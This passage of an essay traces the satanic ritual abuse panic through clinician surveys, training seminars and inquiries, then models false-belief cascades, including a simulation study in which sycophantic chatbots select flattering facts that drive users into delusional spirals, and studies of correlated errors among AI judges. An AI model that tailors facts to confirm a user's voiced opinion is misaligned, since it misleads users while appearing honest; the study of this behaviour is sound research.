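Clinicians overwhelmingly believed both that their clients had suffered abuse and that the ritual or religious elements were true. Most agency staff did too, though prosecutors and police were slightly more hesitant about the ritual elements. Clinicians accepted an adult's claim of abuse more readily than a child's, even though the children's cases usually had more evidence.

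Goodman and colleagues then analysed 490 of the clinicians' cases in more detail. The clinicians' belief that the abuse had happened was related to how much evidence there was for it. Their belief in the ritual or religious elements was unrelated to the evidence for those elements, but was related to how many bizarre features the story had and to the victim's age when the abuse supposedly began. So the clinicians weighed evidence when deciding whether someone had abused their client, but seem not to have done so when deciding whether the abuser belonged to a cult.

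The report does not establish why bizarre features mattered. One likely reason is that, as the team found, professionals commonly believed a child could describe such things only after living through them. On that assumption, each additional bizarre detail makes a story more credible. The assumption fails if someone else could have supplied the details.

To test it, the researchers interviewed children aged 3 to 16 about the devil, horror films and satanic symbols. The test was indirect because, for ethical reasons, they did not ask the children directly about ritual abuse. None of the children described satanic sexual abuse, but many knew pieces of the story, such as killing, drinking blood and sacrificing animals. A believer could take this as evidence that the abuse was real, since the children apparently could not have invented the whole story. The researchers concluded instead that children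 were unlikely to produce such reports without help, which could have come from either an abuser or an interviewer.

In 43 of the 490 cases the patient had reportedly repressed the memory, and therapists had diagnosed multiple personality disorder in 68 per cent of these patients. The evidence was again thin. One clinician offered as physical evidence that a client had pointed out babies' graves in a cemetery before she was close enough to read the stones. Twelve cases had medical evidence of abuse, but one clinician reported seven of them and described the evidence only as scars and the like.

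### Conferences, checklists and police seminars

Therapists in different states had learned to expect the same story, often at professional meetings. Noll describes how psychiatrists who specialised in multiple personality reported hundreds of cases between 1984 and 1987, although the standard diagnostic manual had called the condition apparently extremely rare. They had founded an international society in 1983, and its first conference drew more than 300 people. From 1986 some speakers at its annual conferences talked about cults and childhood satanic abuse. By 1990 the society had about 2,000 members and a journal. The people who reported the most cases ran the meetings and edited the journal, which had the psychiatrist Richard Kluft as chief editor and his colleague Bennett Braun as associate editor.

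*Ritual Abuse* (Mulhern, 1992) summarises the anthropologist Sherrill Mulhern's study of the training seminars that mental health professionals attended between 1987 and 1990. She concluded that the seminars were a form of proselytising, designed to convince clinicians, before they began listening to patients, that satanic cults plausibly existed. The diagnostic methods, the treatments and the explanations of why patients got worse all assumed that the cults were real, so a clinician who applied them could not have discovered otherwise.

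Bucky and Dalenberg (1992) used a 50-item questionnaire, completed by 433 professionals in San Diego County, to examine whether a few therapists produced most of the allegations and whether profession, licence or workshop attendance was related to reporting. Neither profession nor licence was related to how often people diagnosed multiple personality, saw ritual abuse patients or noticed the associated symptoms. The workshop data supported only a cautious conclusion, that training may strengthen the association between a loose cluster of symptoms and a single diagnosis. For example, a therapist who once saw nightmares, an eating disorder and gaps in memory as three problems might, after a workshop, see them as one syndrome with one cause.

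*Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (Lanning, 1992) describes police conferences of one to three days that covered heavy metal lyrics, vandalised graves, teenage suicide, human sacrifice and satanists in the White House. Kenneth Lanning, an FBI agent who specialised in crimes against children, noticed that presenters could document some of these things, such as graffiti and damaged cemeteries, and let the audience infer that the rest was documented too. They also showed videotapes of tabloid television as evidence. Officers accepted these tapes even though they laughed at tabloid stories about other crimes and knew how badly the press reported their own cases.

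Handouts travelled further than the speakers. Officers photocopied them and passed them on, often with no author or source named. The handouts Lanning collected listed anywhere from 8 to 110 satanic holidays. At a national child abuse conference, he watched more than 100 people copy down a list of 29 symptoms of satanic ritual abuse in preschool children. One symptom was a preoccupation with urine and faeces, which is common in four-year-olds.

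Patients were hearing the same stories. The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz told Lanning that people could acquire false memories from vivid accounts in survivors' groups, books, films and television, and most efficiently under hypnosis. He said these people were often hazy and unsure at first, but defended the memories vigorously once others supported them. Braun told Deseret News in 1994 that television and reading had contaminated what people said in therapy.

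Experts then took similarities between the stories as confirmation. In one case Lanning describes, satanic crime experts vouched for a woman who claimed to be 15, deaf and mute, and to have been held by a cult for three years. Investigators found that she was 27, could hear and speak, and had made at least three similar false reports. The experts had treated the match between her account and what they knew about satanists as corroboration, but she had read the same books as the experts when she was in mental hospitals.

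### An official body that was persuaded

The same process could convince a government committee. In March 1990 a state commission in Utah set up a task force that included a judge, a police captain, a paediatrician and leaders of parent-teacher groups. Some members already believed in ritual abuse, others were sceptical and a few were undecided. The Utah State Task Force on Ritual Abuse (1992) reported that it read the literature and heard presentations from its expert members, but found the testimony of survivors and parents particularly persuasive.

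Its report offered five points as evidence. Victims who did not know each other had named the same perpetrators, children's recent reports resembled adults' memories from decades before, and people in different states and countries described identical acts. Courts had convicted people in cases with ritual elements. The fifth, which the report called perhaps the most persuasive, was that patients got well once therapists dealt with their memories of ritual abuse.

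Three of these points depend on the witnesses being independent, and the task force's bibliography gives reason to doubt that they were. It listed *Michelle Remembers*, a checklist of symptoms by the psychologist Catherine Gould, a paper by Braun and colleagues on 37 patients, and a report by a similar task force in Los Angeles. A therapist, parent or patient who had read a few of these would know what a ritual abuse story contained. A patient's recovery also does not show that the memory was true, since patients may improve for other reasons, such as having a sympathetic listener.

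The task force also explained away most of the evidence that could have counted against the claims. It said that cults destroyed physical evidence and programmed survivors to contradict or withdraw their accounts. It asked whether courts should reconsider excluding evidence that witnesses had recalled under hypnosis. One member, the psychologist D. Corydon Hammond, was president of the American Society of Clinical Hypnosis. A month after the report came out, he gave a lecture on hypnosis and ritual abuse, *The Greenbaum Speech* (Hammond, 1992), at a conference in Virginia, and a company sold tapes and transcripts of it.

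The governor recommended $250,000 for investigators, and the task force called for training for therapists, police, health workers and teachers. The task force also cited a poll in which 90 per cent of Utahns believed that ritual child sexual abuse was occurring. Its members had spoken on television and to newspapers for two years, so they may have contributed to that figure, but they were not the only influence. A Salt Lake City newspaper had printed a Mormon leader's confidential report endorsing the conspiracy theory in October 1991, shortly before the poll appeared, according to a paper published by CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions.

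### What changed Kenneth Lanning's mind

Lanning heard the first allegations in 1983 and 1984 and "tended to believe them". He had learned from years of work on strange sexual crimes that almost anything was possible, and he could conceive of a few powerful people occasionally killing in a ritual and getting away with it. In February 1985 he coordinated the first national seminar on such cases, at the FBI Academy, helping to build the network he later criticised. Some people blamed him for helping to create the hysteria.

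Lanning changed his mind as the number of cases grew. By 1992 hundreds of people were accusing thousands of offenders of murdering tens of thousands of victims. Police had dug up the places witnesses named and found no bodies. Believers explained that the cults used portable ovens or hid their victims beneath legitimate graves. Lanning answered that a killing with blood and mutilation leaves traces that are even harder to remove than a body.

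He also compared the stories with the number of murders in the United States, about 23,000 a year. If the stories were true, satanists were killing more than twice as many people as all other murderers combined. Every extra member makes a conspiracy harder to keep secret, because people quarrel, boast and inform on each other to save themselves. Even the Ku Klux Klan, the closest real example he could think of, had members who betrayed it.

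Many experts were convinced because people who had never met told the same story. Lanning came to see this as the main reason for doubt. He pointed out that people who say aliens abducted them also give similar descriptions without having met. One would expect similar stories if the events happened, but also if the tellers had seen the same programmes and talked to therapists who had attended the same seminars.

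Lanning's account of his own conversion is a recollection, and he had an interest in showing that evidence had changed his mind. His earlier writing partly supports him. In *Child Sex Rings*, Lanning (1989) already said that he had begun to question some aspects of the allegations. But there he wrote only that "the validity of the stories was believed to be high", without saying who had believed it. By 1992 he wrote that he had believed it himself.

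He thought that most people who alleged ritual abuse had suffered some form of abuse or trauma, and he worried that molesters went free because prosecutors could not prove the defendants were devil-worshippers. He also held that the amount of proof needed should depend on the consequences of being wrong. A parent or therapist might reasonably believe a story while it affected only the family or the patient. A police officer could not arrest someone on that basis, and a therapist who began to train other therapists or speak on television needed better evidence than one who was only listening to a patient.

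### Jean La Fontaine's inquiry in Britain

After social workers took children from their homes in Rochdale and on the Orkney island of South Ronaldsay, the British Department of Health commissioned Jean La Fontaine to investigate. She surveyed police forces, social services and the NSPCC in England and Wales about cases reported between 1988 and 1991, and studied police files, court papers and interviews. In *Extent and Nature of Organised and Ritual Abuse* (1994), she estimated that about 242 cases of organised abuse occurred each year. About 21 of these involved allegations of ritual or satanic abuse, for a total of 84 over the four years.

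La Fontaine confirmed a ritual element in three cases. In *The Controversy over Satanic Ritual Abuse* (1997), she explains that the rituals were all different and that in each case the main offender, a man, had invented them. Few people took part, and there was no devil worship, human sacrifice or cannibalism. The men claimed mystical or magical powers to entrap the children, impress them and keep them quiet. La Fontaine judged that their aim was sexual and the ritual secondary.

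These three cases make the result on the other 81 more convincing, because material evidence supported what the victims had told the police. The inquiry could therefore recognise ritual when it happened, at least on a small scale, and the larger and bloodier rituals alleged in the other cases should have left more traces. Some of the children in those 81 cases had been sexually abused, but La Fontaine found no evidence of rituals.

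She also examined where the stories came from. In the cases with detailed records, most of what children had supposedly said was adults' interpretation of repeated interviews, informal remarks and disturbed behaviour. *Satanic abuse dismissed as 'myth' by government inquiry* (Waterhouse, 1994) quotes the report's criticism of leading questions, pressure and inducements. The report suggested that interviewers may have used these because they were anxious to find out what had happened. It blamed evangelical Christians and self-proclaimed specialists for the scare. It also suggested that the belief appealed to people who were reluctant to accept that parents would harm their own children, because involvement with the devil explained the harm.

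Among La Fontaine's critics, the psychologist Ashley Conway argued that children's changing stories were consistent with real trauma, because violence can cause amnesia. Others said that the lack of forensic evidence showed only how well the cults hid it. Therapists objected that she had interviewed no adult survivors. La Fontaine told Kitzinger that this would have given her an unrepresentative group of volunteers, whereas the children's cases allowed a national survey.

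That was a reasonable choice, but her figures therefore don't directly cover claims by adults, which were becoming more common as those involving children declined. Another weakness is that, according to a review of her later book, *Speak of the Devil*, the people who answered her survey defined ritual abuse in many different ways, so the 84 cases are those that professionals chose to call ritual abuse.

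### How far experts drove the belief

The surveys only partly support the common description of the panic as expert-driven. About 69 per cent of the American clinicians who replied had encountered no ritual or religion-related case. A small group with a platform spread the stories. Pazder and Braun lectured on ritualised abuse. Braun and Kluft helped to give the stories legitimacy, according to the writer Gary Greenberg, who reposted an article by Noll on the episode. In Britain, Valerie Sinason edited a book on treating survivors. Lanning wrote that many of the police officers who lectured on satanic crime did not investigate such cases.

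These professionals were often experts in something other than ritual abuse. A therapist may be able to tell that a patient is traumatised without knowing what caused it. When experts staked their reputations on a witness, Lanning used to ask prosecutors how many cases of this kind those experts had evaluated before, and the answer was always none. Later the experts did have experience, but by then more and more of them had trained specifically to identify satanic abuse.

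The resisters, who also had credentials, included two anthropologists, Mulhern and La Fontaine, as well as Lanning and several psychiatrists and psychologists. At the multiple personality society's 1990 annual meeting, the psychiatrist Frank Putnam, who had reported about 100 cases of the disorder, shared a panel with Mulhern, Noll and another psychiatrist, George Ganaway. Putnam had read Noll's criticism and wanted him to present it in person.

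Police letters, frightened parents and self-described survivors contributed to the panic alongside experts. In Britain, according to La Fontaine, evangelical Christians led the campaign until psychotherapists took over under the influence of American specialists. But some evangelicals resisted. The Christian Research Institute's *The Hard Facts about Satanic Ritual Abuse* questioned claims that more than 100,000 adult survivors had remembered such abuse in therapy.

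The early doubters had little effect, partly because believers could dismiss them as part of the conspiracy. People accused Lanning of being a satanist who had infiltrated the FBI. According to the blog Neurobonkers, several licensed professionals told Noll after the 1990 panel that they knew he was a witch or a cult member sent to spread disinformation. A listener who believed such accusations would lose trust in each new doubter instead of in the theory.

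Doubt also developed slowly. Lanning privately sought answers for two years before he spoke publicly, and he needed hundreds of cases before he treated the absence of bodies as decisive. Therapists could learn a diagnosis and a treatment from a trainer in one weekend, while doubters could mostly offer them uncertainty. Training on ritual abuse had become what Lanning called a growth industry, with speaking fees, books and tapes. When Mulhern presented her findings, some trainers added a few warnings about hypnosis, but many others kept proselytising.

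Some therapists had a better reason to resist scepticism. Judith Herman, a psychiatrist at Harvard, told Deseret News that a therapist should neither dismiss such a story nor claim to know the truth, because disbelief can harm the patient. This is sensible advice for treatment, but it doesn't justify a therapist repeating the story as fact at a conference.

The doubts eventually had some effect. Braun said in 1994 that he had stopped lecturing on satanic abuse. He had treated more than 200 patients who claimed to have suffered it, and could document that the abuse had not happened in about 10 per cent of the cases. He still thought it probably had happened in about 20 per cent, though he could not prove it.

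### What surveys of belief cannot show

A few therapists, with hundreds of cases each, reported most of the stories. Shaver gave the Los Angeles Times two possible explanations. Everyone in the community might know that these therapists would take such patients and send them there, or the therapists might be helping to create the cases. Either would produce the same survey result, so the survey alone doesn't show whether the therapists created the cases.

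The findings on workshops have a similar problem. If therapists who attended a workshop reported more ritual abuse, the workshop might have taught them to see it, or they might have attended because they already had a puzzling patient. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. Disclosure in therapy is also not enough to show that therapy produced a report. Adults in the American survey usually disclosed ritual abuse in therapy, but so did adults who reported religion-related abuse, and an offender's confession supported some of the latter reports.

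Records of what patients said before they met the therapist would be better evidence. If intake notes showed that most patients arrived with a story of cults, referral would explain the concentration. If the stories emerged only after months of treatment, and mostly with therapists who had attended the seminars, the therapists would be the more likely source. None of the surveys collected such records. They relied on clinicians' memories of their cases, and most of the clinicians who reported cases believed the patients' accounts.

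The totals may also count some people more than once, since a patient who saw two therapists and then went to the police could appear three times among the 12,264 accusations. Surveys of chatbot users will face the same question of what came first. If heavy users hold more false beliefs than light users, the conversations may have produced the beliefs, or people with unusual beliefs may have turned to chatbots to talk about them.

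## Models of how false belief grows

Researchers can study how a belief grows, and not only who holds it, by building a model. They write simple rules for what each person sees and how each person responds, then work out what follows. A model can show that a mechanism could produce widespread false belief, but not that it did so in any particular case.

In the 1990s, economists and legal scholars built two models of how false belief grows to explain fads and public scares. Cognitive scientists recently built a third for conversations with chatbots. None of the models assumes that believers are stupid or ill.

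### People who copy each other

In an information cascade, people copy earlier judgements and set aside their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed that cascades can form among perfectly rational people who only want to be right.

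Suppose clinicians decide one after another whether to accept a new diagnosis, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each has some private evidence, perhaps from a patient, that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also sees what the earlier clinicians decided, but not why.

The first clinician follows their own evidence, so the second can infer that evidence from the first's decision. If the second clinician's evidence agrees, the second makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second clinician tosses a coin.

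Suppose the first two clinicians have accepted the diagnosis, and the third clinician's evidence is against it. If the diagnosis is sound, the chance of two acceptances is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), or 5/9. If it is unsound, the chance is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 2/9. The two acceptances therefore favour the diagnosis by 5 to 2, while the third clinician's own evidence counts against it by only 2 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 4 in favour, so the third clinician accepts whatever their own evidence shows. The fourth clinician therefore learns nothing from the third's decision, faces the same choice and also accepts, as does everyone after that.

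If the first two clinicians disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. After two clinicians, the chance of a correct cascade is 5/9, of a wrong one 2/9, and of starting again 2/9. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is 2/9 divided by 7/9, which is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. After ten clinicians, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 1 in 1,800.

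A clinician who ignored everyone else would be wrong a third of the time, so watching colleagues barely helps. If 100 clinicians pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The group has all the information it needs, but its members don't share most of it.

In Banerjee's starker example, a hundred people must choose between two restaurants, and general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence that B is better, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so the second person follows general opinion and chooses A, as does everyone after that. If the second person had followed their own evidence, the third would have chosen B, and the rest would have followed. Banerjee concludes that a society may do better if it makes some members rely only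 on their own information. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion might withhold the first one from the second doctor. The McMartin interviewers did the opposite when they told each child what the others had said.

The model assumes that people see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. If clinicians could see that evidence, contrary cases would accumulate and the group would eventually change its mind. This assumption fits the panic fairly well, since clinicians often heard at conferences that colleagues had accepted ritual abuse cases as real, without seeing records of the sessions.

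### Why the panic did not collapse at the first doubt

Simple cascades are fragile because everyone in one can work out that it rests on the evidence of one or two people, however many have joined since. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a single public fact can break a cascade, even if that fact is weaker than one person's private evidence. They mention a New Mexico village where growers took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. By 1947, two years after it arrived, 60 per cent of them were planting it, but by 1949 only 3 per cent were, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

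The panic was much more durable than a simple cascade. It began in North America in the early 1980s, crossed the Atlantic by 1986 and was still active in western Europe in the 1990s (Grometstein, 2006). By then police had dug for bodies and found none, and the McMartin prosecution had failed. Either fact should have ended a simple cascade.

The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein offer a better explanation in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, examples of it come to mind more easily, so it seems more likely and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade. Their main cases are American scares, such as the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal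 in New York State, and the ritual abuse panic has the same features.

Repetition is one of those features. In a simple cascade, people know that the tenth person to agree adds no new information. Real listeners are worse at recognising this, and Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repeating a statement made people more inclined to think it true. One person who restates a claim can therefore have some of the effect of a second person endorsing it. Yuhas recounts that during the panic, talk shows and news programmes stoked fears while police officers exchanged tips on identifying pagan symbols.

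Counting each retelling of a story as new evidence makes a belief hard to dislodge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story favours a claim by 2 to 1, and that a listener who starts at even odds hears it from ten people who all got it from the same source. The correct odds are still 2 to 1, but a listener who counts each telling separately arrives at about 1,000 to 1. Then an inquiry publishes findings that count against the claim by 10 to 1. A listener who counted the story once now thinks the claim is probably false, with odds of 5 to 1 against, while one who counted it ten times still thinks it is true, by about 100 to 1.

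The other feature is that dissent is harder than agreement. People sometimes say what they think their audience wants to hear, or say nothing. Kuran and Sunstein point out that someone who agrees with the prevailing view need not explain why, while a doubter must justify the doubt at length and may seem callous. Suppose that 60 of the 100 clinicians at a meeting privately doubt a diagnosis and 50 of them keep quiet. A newcomer hears 40 people in favour and 10 against, and reasonably and sincerely concludes that the profession accepts the diagnosis by four to one. Over time, people who never hear the doubts may not develop any themselves.

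Doubting ritual abuse was risky, because a sceptic could sound like a denier of real abuse or, as Lanning and Noll found, be taken for a member of the cult. Kuran and Sunstein note that listeners discount a denial from someone with a stake in the matter and may even take it as a sign of a cover-up. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that conformity driven by social pressure, unlike a pure cascade, gets stronger as more people join.

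The theory gives no probabilities, so it is much easier to apply to a past scare than to one that is just beginning. Kuran and Sunstein admit that they cannot say exactly why some scares develop differently from others, and that small accidents can make a great difference.

The theory also does not distinguish true claims from false ones. An availability cascade can draw attention to a real but neglected problem, and Kuran and Sunstein think that many do. The same pressures can also silence concern about a serious danger. They probably silenced concern about child sexual abuse at first and later helped bring it attention. If a belief spread through repetition and social pressure, that is therefore a reason to check the evidence for it, but only a weak sign that it is false.

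### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

If repetition from one source can partly substitute for agreement among many, one persistent source may be enough to convince someone. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues model a conversation between a user and a chatbot about a claim the user is unsure of, for example that vaccines are dangerous. The user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who always adjusts a belief by exactly the amount the evidence warrants. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

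1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that the claim is true says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, much like two of the day's headlines.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion that the user has just voiced, and it may be false.
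4. The user updates the belief and the next round begins.

In the simulations, the claim is false and the user starts out 50 per cent confident in it. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and otherwise points away from it. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99 per cent confident in the claim.

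A user who believes the chatbot is impartial should multiply the odds on the false claim by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) each time a reply supports it, and divide them by 1.5 each time a reply contradicts it. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so twenty supporting replies and eight contrary ones have the same effect as twelve supporting ones.

| Net supporting replies | Odds on the false claim | Confidence in it |
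|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38 to 1 | 97% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Each reply in this sequence would move an undecided person only from 50 to 60 per cent confidence. The user gives each one the correct weight for an honest source, but is mistaken about where the replies come from.

Under these settings, the chance that an impartial chatbot misleads a user this badly through bad luck is less than 1 in 130. Sycophancy raises that chance because the user's opinion affects the next reply. Suppose half the replies are sycophantic, which is the low end of the 50 to 70 per cent that the researchers take from a 2025 benchmark as a rough estimate for leading models of the time. An impartial reply supports the false claim 40 per cent of the time, while a sycophantic one supports it whenever the user has just voiced it. Once the user is more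 than 60 per cent confident of the false claim, the next reply is more likely to support it than to contradict it. An undecided user reaches 69 per cent after receiving two more supporting replies than contradicting ones. The user can still recover, but further conversation now tends to strengthen the false belief.

When every reply is sycophantic, half the users become nearly certain of the false claim and the other half nearly certain of the truth. The second half are right by luck, since the chatbot gave neither group any information. A 1980s interviewer who already believed in ritual abuse would instead correspond to a program whose replies supported the same claim whatever the user said. Twelve such replies would convince every undecided user of that claim.

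### Safeguards tested in the simulation

Chandra and colleagues also tested two obvious remedies. The first, a truth constraint, limits the chatbot to accurate statements but still lets it choose which ones to make. The user who worries about vaccines might hear about a child's real and severe allergic reaction, but not about a new study that found no link with autism. Any one fact supports the false claim 40 per cent of the time, so a chatbot with two facts to choose from has at least one that supports it 64 per cent of the time. The truth constraint reduced the number of catastrophic spirals, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, it was measurably higher than for an impartial chatbot.

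The other remedy is a warning. The researchers simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and tries to work out during the conversation how often it is being sycophantic. The rate of catastrophic spirals was much lower at every level of sycophancy, and it fell again once 60 per cent or more of the replies were sycophantic, because such a user soon notices constant flattery and stops listening. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect, and when 10 to 50 per cent of the replies were sycophantic, warned users were still more likely to spiral than users of an impartial chatbot.

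Users who had both a warning and a truthful chatbot spiraled less often than users without a warning. But warned users were more vulnerable to a truthful sycophantic chatbot than to one that made things up. The researchers suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces of flattery than inventions do. These users were simulated, so experiments that test truth constraints on real people are better evidence of what such constraints achieve.

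Chandra and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The simulated user reasons perfectly but learns only from the chatbot, whereas a real person reasons less well but can ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. The result also depends on the user's starting belief. A user who began by giving the false claim a 1 in 1,000 chance would need 29 net supporting replies instead of 12, and would hardly ever voice the claim for the chatbot to support. The model is therefore most relevant to questions on which the user is undecided, such as whether a new idea of their own is any good.

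The model also simplifies the flattery. Its chatbot only offers evidence, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real logs in which chatbots also told users that their ideas had great significance. The simulated rates depend on settings that the modelers chose for plausibility, so they are not forecasts of how many users will come to harm. The modelers report that the general pattern does not depend much on those settings.

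### How much a thousand witnesses are worth

These models describe how someone comes to believe a claim. An outsider who sees that many people believe it, or say they have experienced it, must judge how much their agreement proves. That depends on whether the reports are independent, as with the 20 McMartin children said to have described the same game. A standard formula from survey statistics gives how much weaker the evidence is when they are not.

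Let n be the number of yes-or-no reports, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, one witness's mistake makes another's no more likely. If r is 1, they are always wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short derivation. If each report is a "yes" with probability p, the average of n independent reports has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With correlation r between every pair, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The correlated reports are therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent ones, and that number is

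n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,000 reports with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. The table gives other values, including one for the 12,264 accusations that Goodman's team counted in the United States.

| Number of reports | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
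| 12,264 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Any number of reports with a correlation of r can carry no more information than 1/r independent reports. If the correlation is 0.1, the limit is 10, and reports after the first hundred are almost entirely redundant. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits for estimates with dependent errors.

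Therapists who had learned the same symptom list at the same seminars and used the same methods to look for memories would tend to make the same mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the reports they passed on would reduce the national total to the equivalent of about ten independent witnesses. The correlation was probably higher among the patients of one therapist. If it was 0.5, the psychologist who reported 2,000 cases had the equivalent of two independent witnesses. These figures are only illustrations, because the formula assumes that every pair of reports is equally correlated, which was certainly untrue across the country.

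Nobody has measured r for the allegations, and that would be hard to do without knowing which were true. The formula concerns shared errors, but stories can also match because the events happened. Two sisters who describe the same assault by the same uncle may agree because both were there. The formula therefore cannot rule out that the ritual stories matched because they were true. The missing bodies and blood are much better evidence against that explanation.

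Researchers can measure how correlated AI systems' errors are by giving the systems questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

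Using better models does not necessarily solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on choosing the better of two responses. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Five weaker models, each questioned in two ways to make ten judges, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer by asking two others may therefore get much less than one independent second opinion.

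Asking the same model again adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each of a set of answers ten times. On the main half of the test, the ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, the lower end of what they found, a thousand users who got the same answer to the same question from the same model would provide about as much evidence as two independent witnesses. Someone who knew only that a thousand people agreed might think the matter settled.

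These test questions have fixed wording. In a long personal conversation, a sycophantic model tends to follow the user's ideas, so the discount applies most clearly when the model makes the same mistake with everyone.

The formula also measures only how much information is lost. Hossain and colleagues warn that their figure of 3.5 does not predict how often a majority of the ten judges will be right, or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten. Similarly, an effective count of ten witnesses does not mean that the witnesses are reliable. If the shared source is wrong, all the reports can be wrong.

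The formula also implies that the usual cure for a cascade, letting people see one another's evidence, depends on each person having separate evidence. If a hundred clinicians had pooled case notes from patients who had all read *Michelle Remembers*, they would have found overwhelming agreement, but it would mainly have reflected the book's popularity.

### What the models leave out

In the cascade models, people's private evidence is fixed before anyone forms a belief. During the panic, belief often changed the evidence. Interviewers who believed in ritual abuse asked questions that produced new allegations, which then looked like confirmation. The chatbot model comes closer to the panic because what the user says affects the reply, but its user never creates evidence by questioning other people.

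The models also leave out institutions. They end when a clinician in a cascade accepts or rejects a diagnosis, or when the chatbot's user reaches 99 per cent confidence. They do not predict whether a prosecutor will bring charges or a social worker will remove a child, or how an official who has done so will respond to contrary evidence.

Perhaps the most important thing these models omit is memory. In each one, a false belief is a judgement about the world based on reports from other people or a program, so someone who learns that the source was unreliable can revise it. Many of the people in the panic had vivid scenes in their minds and took them for their own experience. Paul Ingram would not give up even the scene that Richard Ofshe had invented to test him.

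## Experiments on suggestion and false memory

Experimenters know what really happened, which nobody who investigated the panic could know for certain. They can stage an event, or invent one and check with a relative that it never took place, and then question people about it in different ways. Because they decide how each person is questioned, they can also tell what caused the errors. Psychologists ran many such experiments from the 1990s on, mostly with preschool children and university students.

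### Sam Stone's visit

Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, studied 176 children aged three to six at day-care centres. A man called Sam Stone came into each classroom during story time, said hello, remarked that the story was one of his favourites, walked round the room and waved goodbye. He stayed about two minutes and damaged nothing.

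The researchers assigned each classroom to one of four groups:

- The control group heard nothing about Sam Stone beforehand and answered neutral questions once a week for four weeks after his visit.
- The stereotype group heard twelve short stories before the visit in which Sam Stone was kind but clumsy. In one he tripped and broke a Barbie doll's arm. These children then had the same neutral interviews.
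- The suggestion group heard no stories, but the four interviews after the visit assumed that he had torn a book and dirtied a teddy bear. One question was whether he had dirtied the bear on purpose or by accident.
- The last group had both the stories and the misleading interviews.

Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child to describe everything that had happened, then asked whether the child had heard anything about a book or a teddy bear. The interviewer asked children who blamed Sam Stone whether they had seen him do it with their own eyes, and gently challenged those who said yes with questions such as "You didn't really see him do this, did you?" The table gives the results for three- and four-year-olds. The first column of figures counts children, and the others mostly count answers, since the interviewer asked about two misdeeds.

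| Group | Volunteered a misdeed | Blamed him when asked | Claimed to have seen it | Held to it when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stereotype | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestion | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

Five- and six-year-olds did better, but 30 per cent of those who had both the stories and the misleading interviews also volunteered a misdeed. In the control group, where nobody had misled the children, even very young ones gave largely accurate accounts ten weeks later. The stereotype group shows that a bad reputation can produce accusations even when every interview is neutral. There were only eight classrooms, so differences between classes may explain some of the gaps between groups, but the gaps are probably too large for that to be the full explanation.

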